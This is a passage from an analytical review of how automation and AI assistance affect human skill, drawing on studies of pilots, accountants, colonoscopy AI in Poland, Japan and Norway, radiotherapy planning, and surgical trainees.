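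An operator's knowledge of the plant also fades. People recall things more easily if they use them often, and Bainbridge thought that operators learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results. They also need a sense of what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have time.

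Watching the system is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Screeners looking for rare targets have a similar problem.

Bainbridge also expected the damage to appear late. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, so they still have their old skills, but their successors never had the chance to develop them. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or training them on simulators if that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at stepping in.

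Her paper is mainly an argument and does not measure how fast skill declines. It also applies only partly to triage. A plant operator may go months without having to step in, whereas a radiologist in a programme that clears low-risk mammograms reads suspicious ones all day. The radiologist still gets practice with difficult cases, so whether she loses skill depends on how much she was learning from the routine ones.

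### How fast unused skills decay

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined experiments that trained people in a task, then tested them both straight after training and after a period without practice. Across the 178 results left after removing outliers, performance fell by an average of 0.95 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person did about as well after the break as someone who ranked 17th from the bottom out of 100 straight after training.

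Longer breaks generally led to larger losses, but the pattern was uneven.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | Almost none |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

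The dip in skill loss between the second week and the third month of disuse probably appears because each row combines different experiments with different tasks. People do not recover the skill during that time. The abstract gives a loss of 1.4 after more than a year, slightly higher than the figure in the full results, and both figures are based on only three results.

Skill loss was also greater for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than for physical tasks (1.15 compared with 0.75). Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by 0.32. These two comparisons overlap, because researchers measured accuracy more often for cognitive tasks (87% of results) than for physical tasks (72%). Some of the greater loss on cognitive tasks may therefore come from how researchers measured performance.

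Arthur and colleagues' results may not apply well to radiologists. They might suggest that skill at reading mammograms decays quickly, because it is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy. But 88% of the results came from laboratory studies, often of people who had only just learned the task, while radiologists have years of practice. Arthur and colleagues also did not focus on perceptual skills, which are a large part of reading images.

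*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) gives a better estimate of how quickly skill fades, though for procedures that involve movement, which are a different kind of skill. It combined 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Occasional chances to perform the task may have affected the rate of loss, which matters here because triage reduces practice without ending it.

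Skills learned in workplace training may fade less. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear straight-line relationship between the loss and the length of the break. Together, these reviews make it very likely that people lose skill when they stop practising, but they do not give a rate of loss for a radiologist who still reads a third as many images as before.

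### A simple model of practice

A small model with invented numbers can show what partial practice might do. Let $S$ be the share of cases a professional would get right unaided, and let $p$ be the share of cases she works without the tool. In each period, practice moves her towards her best level, $S_{\max}$, and disuse moves her towards a floor, $S_{\min}$:

$$
S_{\text{next}} = S + g\,p\,(S_{\max} - S) - d\,(1-p)\,(S - S_{\min}).
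$$

Here $g$ is the rate of learning and $d$ the rate of forgetting. Her skill settles where the gain equals the loss:

$$
S^* = \frac{g\,p\,S_{\max} + d\,(1-p)\,S_{\min}}{g\,p + d\,(1-p)}.
$$

Suppose $g = 0.10$, $d = 0.05$, $S_{\max} = 0.90$ and $S_{\min} = 0.60$. If she works every case unaided, her skill settles at 0.90. If software clears 64% of the cases, as in the earlier example of 10,000 mammograms, then $p = 0.36$ and her skill settles at about 0.76.

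The fall is slow. If each period is a month, she is still at 0.87 after three months and 0.82 after a year. A short trial could therefore miss most of the loss even if it tested her without the tool.

The result also depends heavily on the rate of forgetting. With $d = 0.05$, the skill of someone who stopped practising altogether would fall halfway from 0.90 to 0.60 in about 13.5 months, which is close to the 2025 estimate for speed. A $d$ of about 0.10 would match the estimate for accuracy, and the radiologist's skill would then settle at 0.71. Both estimates come from skills that involve movement, so they are only a rough check on the model.

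A more serious weakness is that the model treats all cases as equally instructive. In the earlier example, the radiologists' pile contained only 36% of the mammograms but 67 of the 70 cancers. If a radiologist keeps her skill by seeing cancers, she has lost little practice. The table uses the original rates of learning and forgetting and changes only what counts as practice.

| What counts as practice | $p$ | Skill settles at |
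|---|---|---|
| Reading cancers | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Reading any image | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Reading images without software marks, when the software marks every image she reads | 0 | 0.60 |

The same triage could therefore lower her performance by 1 percentage point or by 30. A pile with more cancers and more difficult images might improve her skill by giving her better practice than the ordinary list did. But she may need to see thousands of normal images to know how much healthy breasts vary. If so, triage could leave her as good as before at spotting cancers but worse at recognising unusual normal tissue, a difference that a single skill score would not show.

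The model also uses the share of cases rather than their number, so it predicts the same loss of skill even if the programme gives the radiologist enough extra images to restore her old workload. She may learn little from practice if she never finds out whether she was right.

### What happened to pilots' hand-flying

Airline pilots are the best-studied professionals whose routine work has been automated. On a typical flight, an autopilot moves the controls and a flight management computer handles navigation. Even when pilots fly by hand, they often follow a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer.

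Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. He turned off the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle, and shut down one engine. The pilots had to follow a radio beam towards the runway through cloud and a changing crosswind. They could not see the runway at the height where they had to decide whether to land, so they had to climb away.

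An examiner rated 78% of the pilots as flying to a desirable standard and 22% as tolerable but weaker. None had failed the licence check just before the experiment. In a 2010 journal article, Ebbatson and his colleagues reported that pilots' performance, especially how well they held the right speed, was related to how much they had flown by hand recently. Longer-term experience of manual flying mattered less. Most of the pilots (77%) believed that flying a highly automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse.

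The study compared different pilots at a single point in time, so it did not measure any pilot's skill declining. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may also choose to do it more often, which would produce the same relationship. The licence check may have made the effect of lost practice look smaller, because the pilots had just spent time in the simulator and may have been less rusty than usual.

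Long-haul pilots get even less practice, because they make fewer landings. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at a European airline. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous month, and the first officers 16.6. Near the end of a simulated flight, the autopilot and flight director failed and the pilots had to land by hand. Seven captains strayed outside the limits that pilots must stay within to keep their licences, compared with two first officers. The airline had scheduled almost all the pilots to take part, which reduces the risk that only confident pilots came forward.

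However, the captains were on average 20 years older than the first officers and flew a much heavier aircraft. Both groups had four simulator sessions a year, but the captains' latest sessions had focused on operational decisions, while the first officers' had focused on manual flying. The difference may be partly due to what they had practised in the simulator.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, separated some of these influences. It tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a manual approach, in four equal groups: captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type was the strongest predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice was a much stronger predictor than total flying hours or time since flight school. These results make age or rank a less likely explanation, though the fleets may differ in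 other ways.

Pilots on both fleets use automation, so the comparison mainly shows what happens when pilots have fewer chances to land, although the paper's subtitle attributes the difference to automation. Having fewer chances to practise may be a closer parallel to triage than automation is. A radiologist with 20 years' experience may not be able to rely on that experience if she has read few cases recently.

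Pilots may also be poor judges of their own skill. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reported that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for their licences. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the 30 pilots in the study flew five manoeuvres in a simulator. About 75% said they often practised basic instrument skills, yet the average grades were well below the acceptable level.

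Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press article, reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear triggering alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. It also reports that simulator training alone is not enough. An analysis at one large airline found that 30% of pilots used the rudder excessively after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This may be a sign of lost skill, but there is no earlier measurement to compare it with.

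### Hand-flying and keeping track of the flight

To fly without automation, a pilot has to steer, know where the aircraft is, remember what comes next and notice when an instrument is wrong. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested these skills separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, volunteered for about five hours of simulator testing.

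The pilots' hand-flying was somewhat rusty but mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automation off. They had much more trouble when they had to navigate with charts and older radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. Only one pilot got through the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum permitted height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

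These pilots could still operate the radio equipment. They made their worst errors when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. Four of them read an altitude on the chart and said it aloud, but did not descend to it.

The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. The pilots were better at noticing a problem than at diagnosing it and keeping it from affecting the flight.

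Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots lose these skills if they let their attention drift while the computer navigates. The researchers asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors, and the frequency of these thoughts accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. This fits the idea that following the computer's work helps pilots keep their skills, but being distracted in the simulator may simply have caused more mistakes that day.

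The study did not test the same pilots earlier, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. Its results agree with an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots trained to proficiency and then did not fly for four months. Those pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their memory for procedures and their awareness of the aircraft's position deteriorated. This difference also matches Arthur and colleagues' finding that skill at cognitive tasks decays more than skill at physical ones.

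Cognitive skill matters more than manual skill for diagnosis or judging. A radiologist does little that resembles steering, but she has to decide where to look, compare findings and recognise when something does not fit. The pilots' well-preserved hand-flying is therefore weak evidence that she would keep her skill.

### Air France 447

People, including Haslbeck and colleagues, often cite Air France flight 447 as an example of what happens when pilots lose their manual skills. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, which means its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people on board died when the aircraft hit the Atlantic.

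In its 2012 final report, the BEA, the French accident investigator, noted that the two co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there.

The accident fits the pattern Bainbridge described: the automation stopped working at a difficult moment, and people with little practice at the task had to take over. It shows that this can happen to a qualified crew, with catastrophic results, but not that these pilots had lost a skill. Nobody knows how they would have handled the same failure earlier in their careers, and the gap in their training suggests that they may never have learned to handle it. Confusing instruments and warnings, and the way the crew worked together, may have mattered as much. One accident also cannot show whether automation makes flying more dangerous overall, because there is no record of the accidents automation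 has prevented.

Casner and colleagues tested a similar fault in their experiment by making every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Of the 16 pilots, 15 worked out what was happening. But 15 also followed the false readings until a stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. This suggests that unreliable airspeed readings are hard for experienced pilots in general. The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had flown less automated aircraft, so it could not measure how much of the difficulty came from automation.

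### An accounting firm that removed its software

Skill can also disappear in an office, with no emergency to reveal the loss. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm that used software to automate its fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things such as buildings and machinery over time. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found they could no longer do the work properly themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was in use.

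This case study covers one firm and includes no test of the accountants' skill before the software arrived, so it can't be used to estimate how common such losses are or how large this one was. It does show why managers should not take a lack of complaints as evidence that staff have kept their skills. As long as the software works correctly, the finished accounts look the same whether or not anyone in the office could have produced them.

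### How flying differs from diagnosis and judging

An airline has a better chance of noticing the problem. Pilots practise and take tests in simulators that closely reproduce the cockpit, and rules limit how long they can go without flying on instruments. A simulator records exactly how far a pilot strays from the correct path, and the pilot can see the error within seconds and try again.

Radiologists get slow feedback on their daily work, but they can practise on old mammograms whose outcomes are known. Judges can't practise this way on past cases where the defendant was jailed, because nobody can find out how that defendant would have behaved if released.

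The tools also fail differently. When an autopilot disconnects, the pilot knows he has to take over. When triage software wrongly clears a mammogram, nobody reads it, so even a radiologist with excellent unaided skill cannot correct the mistake. Her skill matters for the images she still reads. If the programme has to switch the software off, it matters for every image, because she would suddenly have to read a full list again, including the routine images she had stopped seeing.

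Some of these differences favour the radiologist. She doesn't have to act within seconds, as a pilot does when an aircraft is failing, and she can ask a colleague to look at a difficult image. She also keeps practising on the suspicious cases, whereas a long-haul captain may go weeks between manual landings. The flying studies give good reason to test radiologists and judges for loss of skill, but we cannot use their figures to predict how much skill those professionals would lose.

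## What studies of clinicians have found

To find out whether using a tool has weakened clinicians' skills, researchers need to estimate the skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi define, which compares how clinicians perform just after losing a tool with how they would have performed had they never used it. Once an endoscopist has used AI for three months, researchers can't observe how that person would have performed without those months of use, so they have to estimate it from other clinicians or from the same clinician's past. The best attempts so far come from colonoscopy.

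### A trial that could measure lost skill

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising clinicians and staggering both the arrival and the removal of the tool. Some clinicians have it throughout the trial and some never do. Others start without it and receive it at a randomly chosen time, and the rest start with it and lose it at a randomly chosen time. At each time $t$, researchers can then calculate

$$
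\hat{\lambda}_t = \bar{Y}_t(\text{tool removed at } t) - \bar{Y}_t(\text{no tool so far}),
$$

where $\bar{Y}_t$ is a group's average outcome at that time. Suppose that in month seven, endoscopists who have just lost the software find growths in 24% of patients, while those who have not yet had it find them in 27% (invented figures). The estimate is a loss of 3 percentage points. A change in patients or workload that month would affect both groups, so it would not look like lost skill. Clinicians who lose the tool stay without it until the trial ends, so the trial could also show how quickly they recover, although the formal definition covers only the first decision after the loss.

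This design needs many clinicians. A trial with $T$ time points has $2T$ schedules, and each schedule needs at least one clinician. The best-known colonoscopy study had nineteen endoscopists. With nine time points there would be 18 schedules, so almost every schedule would have only one doctor, and the results would mostly reflect differences between the doctors. The design also assumes that one clinician's use of the tool does not affect her colleagues' decisions, which is doubtful in a department where people discuss cases.

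Most trials are simpler, and few of those that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with changing behaviour. In one common design, researchers randomise each decision, so the same clinician uses the tool for some decisions and not for others. If using the tool changes how she works, it also changes how she treats patients in the comparison group, and the trial gives a wrong estimate of the effect of full adoption.

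### Four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that the same 19 endoscopists did without AI before and after their centres introduced it. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using software that marks suspected polyps on the screen. From then on, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study covered about three months before the change and three months after it, but left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change so staff could get used to the software. The endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

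The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% mentioned earlier was in the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. It compares 795 procedures before the change with 648 after it, and the drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. That drop is the sum of two parts:

$$
Y_{\text{exposed, after}} - Y_{\text{never, before}} = \left(Y_{\text{exposed, after}} - Y_{\text{never, after}}\right) + \left(Y_{\text{never, after}} - Y_{\text{never, before}}\right).
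$$

The first bracket is close to the skilling effect, except that these endoscopists kept using AI on other days. The second bracket is the change that would have occurred that winter without the software. The study cannot separate the two because it had no group of endoscopists who never used AI.

The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%. Endoscopists find adenomas more often in men and in older people, so the lower age would reduce detection and the larger share of men would increase it. Adjusting for both barely changed the result (the odds ratio went from 0.70 to 0.69). But the adjustment used only two age groups, split at 60, and more than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for the colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably still affect the result.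 She also finds it unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random.

The endoscopists also did more procedures, with the number rising from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a heavier schedule could have tired the doctors or left them less time. Their total work probably rose by less than this, because the study counted only diagnostic procedures and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used some of the time freed from screening to see patients from the waiting list, who may have had fewer adenomas than earlier patients.

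The researchers also had no record of withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the instrument out. A doctor who hurries will find fewer adenomas even if her ability to spot them hasn't declined. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests that the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead. If he is right, patients would be no better off, though a habit may be easier to correct than a loss of skill.

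*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists another published objection, that the study's other outcomes did not fall significantly, which it calls hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. The objection is weaker than it looks. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, in proportion with the detection rate. Advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about half to a rise of about half.

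The fall was also uneven. Five of the 19 endoscopists were women, and their detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That might explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but it doesn't explain well why they fell at all four.

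On days with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, 2.9 percentage points above their unaided rate in the same months but 3.1 points below their rate before the software arrived. The second difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, 0.63 to 1.02). Budzyń and colleagues argue that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with endoscopists whom AI had already made worse. Wang and Baiocchi describe the same problem with alternating designs. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had used AI. A simpler possible explanation for the Polish figures is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would have lowered both rates and could still have left AI ahead of unaided colonoscopy.

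### Three years at a Japanese centre

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists for much longer. From January 2021 to December 2023, a Japanese centre had detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched patients with similar characteristics and analysed 2,356 colonoscopies from each group. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists performed the procedures.

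To see whether performance changed over time, the researchers used cumulative sums. In the simplest version, $x_i$ is 1 if the endoscopist finds an adenoma in patient $i$ and 0 if not, $r$ is the expected rate, and the running total after $n$ patients is

$$
C_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - r).
$$

If an endoscopist is expected to find adenomas in 25% of patients and finds them in 30 of 100, her line ends at +5. The line rises while she does better than expected and falls while she does worse.

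Okumura and colleagues grouped the endoscopists by their detection rate before they used the software. In procedures without AI, those who had started at 25% or more kept improving, and those who had started lower showed no significant change.

This is reassuring, but it does not measure the software's effect on skill, because the study had no endoscopists who never used the software. Endoscopists may improve through experience over three years. If practice added 4 points to an endoscopist's detection rate and reliance on AI took away 2 (invented figures), she would still appear to improve. Because of regression to the mean, high detectors would tend to score lower later, which makes their improvement more convincing. Low detectors would tend to score higher, so their flat results could hide a small loss.

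*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, describes it as the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, which is a stronger claim than the design allows. The editorial notes that the study took place at one centre, left out beginners and had developers of the software among its authors. It also says that Budzyń and colleagues found losses especially among less experienced endoscopists after AI was withdrawn, but all 19 endoscopists were experienced and the software was still in use on other days.

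In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East suggested that the software may distract endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths. They pointed out that the Japanese endoscopists found more large adenomas, high-grade adenomas and invasive cancers without the software than with it. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team confirmed the differences for high-grade adenomas (4.6% without AI, 3.0% with it) and invasive cancers (1.8% and 0.7%), but said that the numbers were small and that overall detection of advanced growths did not differ significantly.

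Part of this difference looks less alarming in the counts. Endoscopists found almost equal numbers of high-grade adenomas in the two groups of 2,356 patients, 79 without AI and 72 with it. But 79 is 4.6% of about 1,720, not 2,356, so the percentages may be shares of the growths found rather than of the patients. If so, finding many extra small adenomas with the software would lower the percentage of serious ones even if nobody missed any. The cancer counts still differ, at 31 without AI and 16 with it. The software may have distracted the endoscopists, or, because the study was not randomised, more patients with cancer may have gone to the rooms without it. The dispute is about what endoscopists find while the software is on, so it does not show whether using the software changed their unaided skill.

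### Before, during and after in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 endoscopists performed at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each endoscopist aimed to do at least 100 before using AI, 100 with it and 100 after they stopped using it. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp they judged to be 5 mm or larger. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

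| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and neither group's detection rate changed significantly after the software was removed. The apparent rise in the less experienced group's rate is mostly due to a change in who did the colonoscopies. Three endoscopists with low detection rates did only 14 to 25 each in the last phase. If all seven endoscopists in the group had kept their starting rates, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%.

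Everyone went through the phases in the same order, a weakness the study shares with the other two. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that endoscopists may gain or lose skill over time for other reasons. This matters most for the less experienced group, who may have been improving anyway and whose last phase came on average about 17 months after the first.

The experienced endoscopists' patients also changed slightly. The share who came for follow-up of earlier polyps or cancer fell from 11.4% to 8.0%, and these patients are much more likely than others to have polyps. A rough calculation from the detection rates for each type of referral suggests that the change in referrals alone would have lowered the group's detection rate by about 0.6 percentage points, roughly half the observed fall. The odds ratios in the table adjust for which endoscopist did each procedure but not for these differences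 between patients.

The experienced group may also have relied on the software too little to lose any skill. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. Other hospitals have had similar results. Zhou reports that in a trial at her own hospital, Stanford, endoscopists found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with AI and 41.8% without it. Endoscopists can rely on a tool even if it doesn't improve their results, but these findings make it harder to assume that routine use always creates dependence.

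### Why the results may not conflict

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| When they worked without AI | On days between AI days | In rooms without the software, while others had it | After giving up the software |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma or cancer | Trend in finding at least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
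| Unaided result | Down 6.0 points | No decline, and gains among high detectors | Experienced group down 1.1 points, possibly by chance |

The result for the experienced Norwegian endoscopists was not statistically significant, but it does not rule out a real loss. The interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12, which would take a detection rate of 28.3% down to about 23.1% or up to about 30.7%. The data are therefore compatible with a loss of about 5 points, a gain of about 2, or no change. The researchers had planned the study to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, so it could easily miss a smaller change in either direction.

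The intervals for the Polish and Norwegian estimates also overlap. The adjusted odds ratio in Poland was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89), so both studies are compatible with a true value between 0.76 and 0.89. Dividing the Polish odds ratio by the Norwegian one gives 0.74 (interval roughly 0.54 to 1.03), so chance could account for the gap. This calculation treats the two studies' outcomes as the same, although they differ.

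The difference in outcomes matters because AI mostly helps endoscopists find small growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which the share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7% with AI. If endoscopists who relied on AI became worse only at spotting adenomas this small, the Polish measure would fall while the Norwegian one, which ignores polyps under 5 mm, would stay the same. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation, but the number was too small to test it.

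Doctors also judge polyp size by eye, and their judgments differ. The Norwegian measure includes some growths that the Polish one left out, such as sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and can also become cancer. Pedersen and colleagues cite a conversion factor of 0.68 for estimating adenoma detection from polyp detection, but it applies to polyps of all sizes. The published Japanese result is a trend over time, not a before-and-after difference. An average of the three studies would therefore have no clear meaning.

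Timing may also explain some of the difference. The endoscopists in Poland switched between days with AI and days without it, whereas those in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists averaged 174 procedures each in the last phase. If an endoscopist's detection rate fell 6 points when she lost the tool and recovered steadily over her next 60 procedures, her average loss over 174 procedures would be only about 1 point. The study could not have distinguished this from no loss at all. Nobody has yet published the Norwegian results procedure by procedure, which would show whether there was an early dip.

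### Marking images and removing cases

All three studies, including the Polish one, tested software that marks suspicious spots while the endoscopist still examines every patient. They therefore tested whether this kind of assistance erodes skill, but did not test triage that clears cases.

The two kinds of tool could damage skill in different ways. Budzyń and colleagues think that endoscopists who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on, but it did not show how they look once AI is off. A radiologist who reads triaged images without AI marks still has to search each one herself, so she may keep that habit but lose familiarity with ordinary normal images. If the software also marks the images she reads, as in AITIC, both problems could occur. The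 6-point fall in Poland could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of clearing cases.

### Radiology and radiotherapy planning

There is much less evidence on unaided skill in other specialties. *Augmentation or erosion?* covers medical AI broadly, with searches up to August 2026. Of the nine studies on which its main findings rest, only the Polish one tested unaided skill after routine use of AI. Its author chose the studies and did not try to find every relevant one, so others may exist. The mammography experiments described earlier mostly tested radiologists' immediate responses to AI advice. None tested what radiologists could do alone after months of using AI.

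Radiotherapy staff have reported losing skill, but nobody tested their skills. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year studying cancer specialists at a North American hospital group with five sites. Software drafted a plan of where the radiation should go and how strong it should be, and the specialists reviewed and adjusted the draft. The researchers worked with 42 people, including doctors, physicists and administrators, and held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud as they worked.

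Planning became 15% faster and staff said they felt more confident. After a few months, though, some grew uneasy. One specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted approving plans too quickly. Others accepted suggestions they could not explain. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that manual skills had atrophied, but they did not compare plans staff made without the software before the year with plans they made without it afterward.

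These accounts are weaker evidence than measured performance. A specialist who approves plans too quickly may have become careless with the software but still be fully able to plan without it. People also judge their own skills poorly, as the pilots and accountants described earlier did, so radiotherapy staff who reported no problem may still have lost skill.

The interviews concern a kind of automation that the colonoscopy studies did not cover. Endoscopists who use AI still carry out the whole examination, but specialists who start from a draft plan made by software no longer practise making one. If lack of practice is what reduces skill, planning software may pose a greater risk than software that marks polyps, and a test of unaided planning would be more likely to detect a loss.

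## How beginners learn when software does the routine work

The endoscopists in the colonoscopy studies had all learned to work unaided before they used AI. A trainee who starts with the software has no earlier skill to lose, so her performance may never fall, even if she ends up much weaker than she would have been without it. In the practice model described earlier, a beginner and an expert who get the same practice settle at the same level, but only the expert's skill declines. To detect the beginner's loss, researchers have to compare her with people who trained another way.

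### What beginners need

Beginners need to see many ordinary cases to learn how much healthy people vary. They also learn more easily if they start with simple cases and move on to harder ones, and if someone promptly tells them when they are wrong.

Triage that clears cases removes many of the ordinary and simple ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 mammograms, it could cut the normal images each radiologist reads by nearly two-thirds, leaving the ones the software found most suspicious. An experienced radiologist can remember thousands of ordinary mammograms from before the software, but a trainee can't. If the programme sorted by uncertainty instead, the trainee would also not get to see many of the obvious cancers. Her supervisors might then decide that the remaining images are too difficult for a beginner and read them themselves.

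Trainees can learn less from correction when software marks the image first. If a trainee calls an image normal and her supervisor points out a cancer, she can work out what she overlooked. But if software marks the cancer before she has looked, she may just agree with it. Her supervisor then has no mistake to correct, and neither of them knows whether she would have found the cancer alone.

Research on beginners has mostly examined marks, chatbots and surgical robots, not triage that clears cases. The claim that losing routine cases harms beginners is therefore still an inference.

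### Never-skilling and mis-skilling

Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. *AI as Teammate* describes a second-year resident (a doctor in specialist training) whose AI-generated note was flawless in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. A supervisor who read only the note would not have noticed the problem. This anecdote does not show that AI caused it, since a resident might also struggle to explain a note she had written herself.

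Mis-skilling means learning a tool's errors as if they were correct practice. The same paper describes an experiment in which medical students diagnosed less accurately with misleading AI explanations than with none. Their confidence also stopped matching how often they were right. A wrong answer given while the explanation is on the screen may only be automation bias, but it becomes mis-skilling if the student later makes the same mistake on her own.

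In a letter on the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raised a related concern that endoscopy trainees who learn to wait for AI marks might never develop an expert's way of searching. They cited the eye-movement experiment mentioned earlier, in which the marks also led endoscopists to mistake normal tissue for polyps more often. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues wrote that evidence on less experienced endoscopists is scarce.

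### Surgical trainees and the robot

Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) examines a similar loss of practice in robotic surgery, drawing on two years of observation at five sites and interviews at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. The robot makes no decisions, and a surgeon controls its arms from a console, so the study is about trainees losing work to a machine, not about AI advice.

Open surgery usually takes four hands, so the surgeon needs the trainee's help. With a surgical robot, the surgeon can operate alone. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a trainee who takes the lead in an open prostate operation. Six months later, in a four-hour robotic operation, she would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), Beane said trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice" overall. The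 practice they did get was also worse, because surgeons corrected them constantly and often took back control, leaving them no time to get into difficulty and recover.

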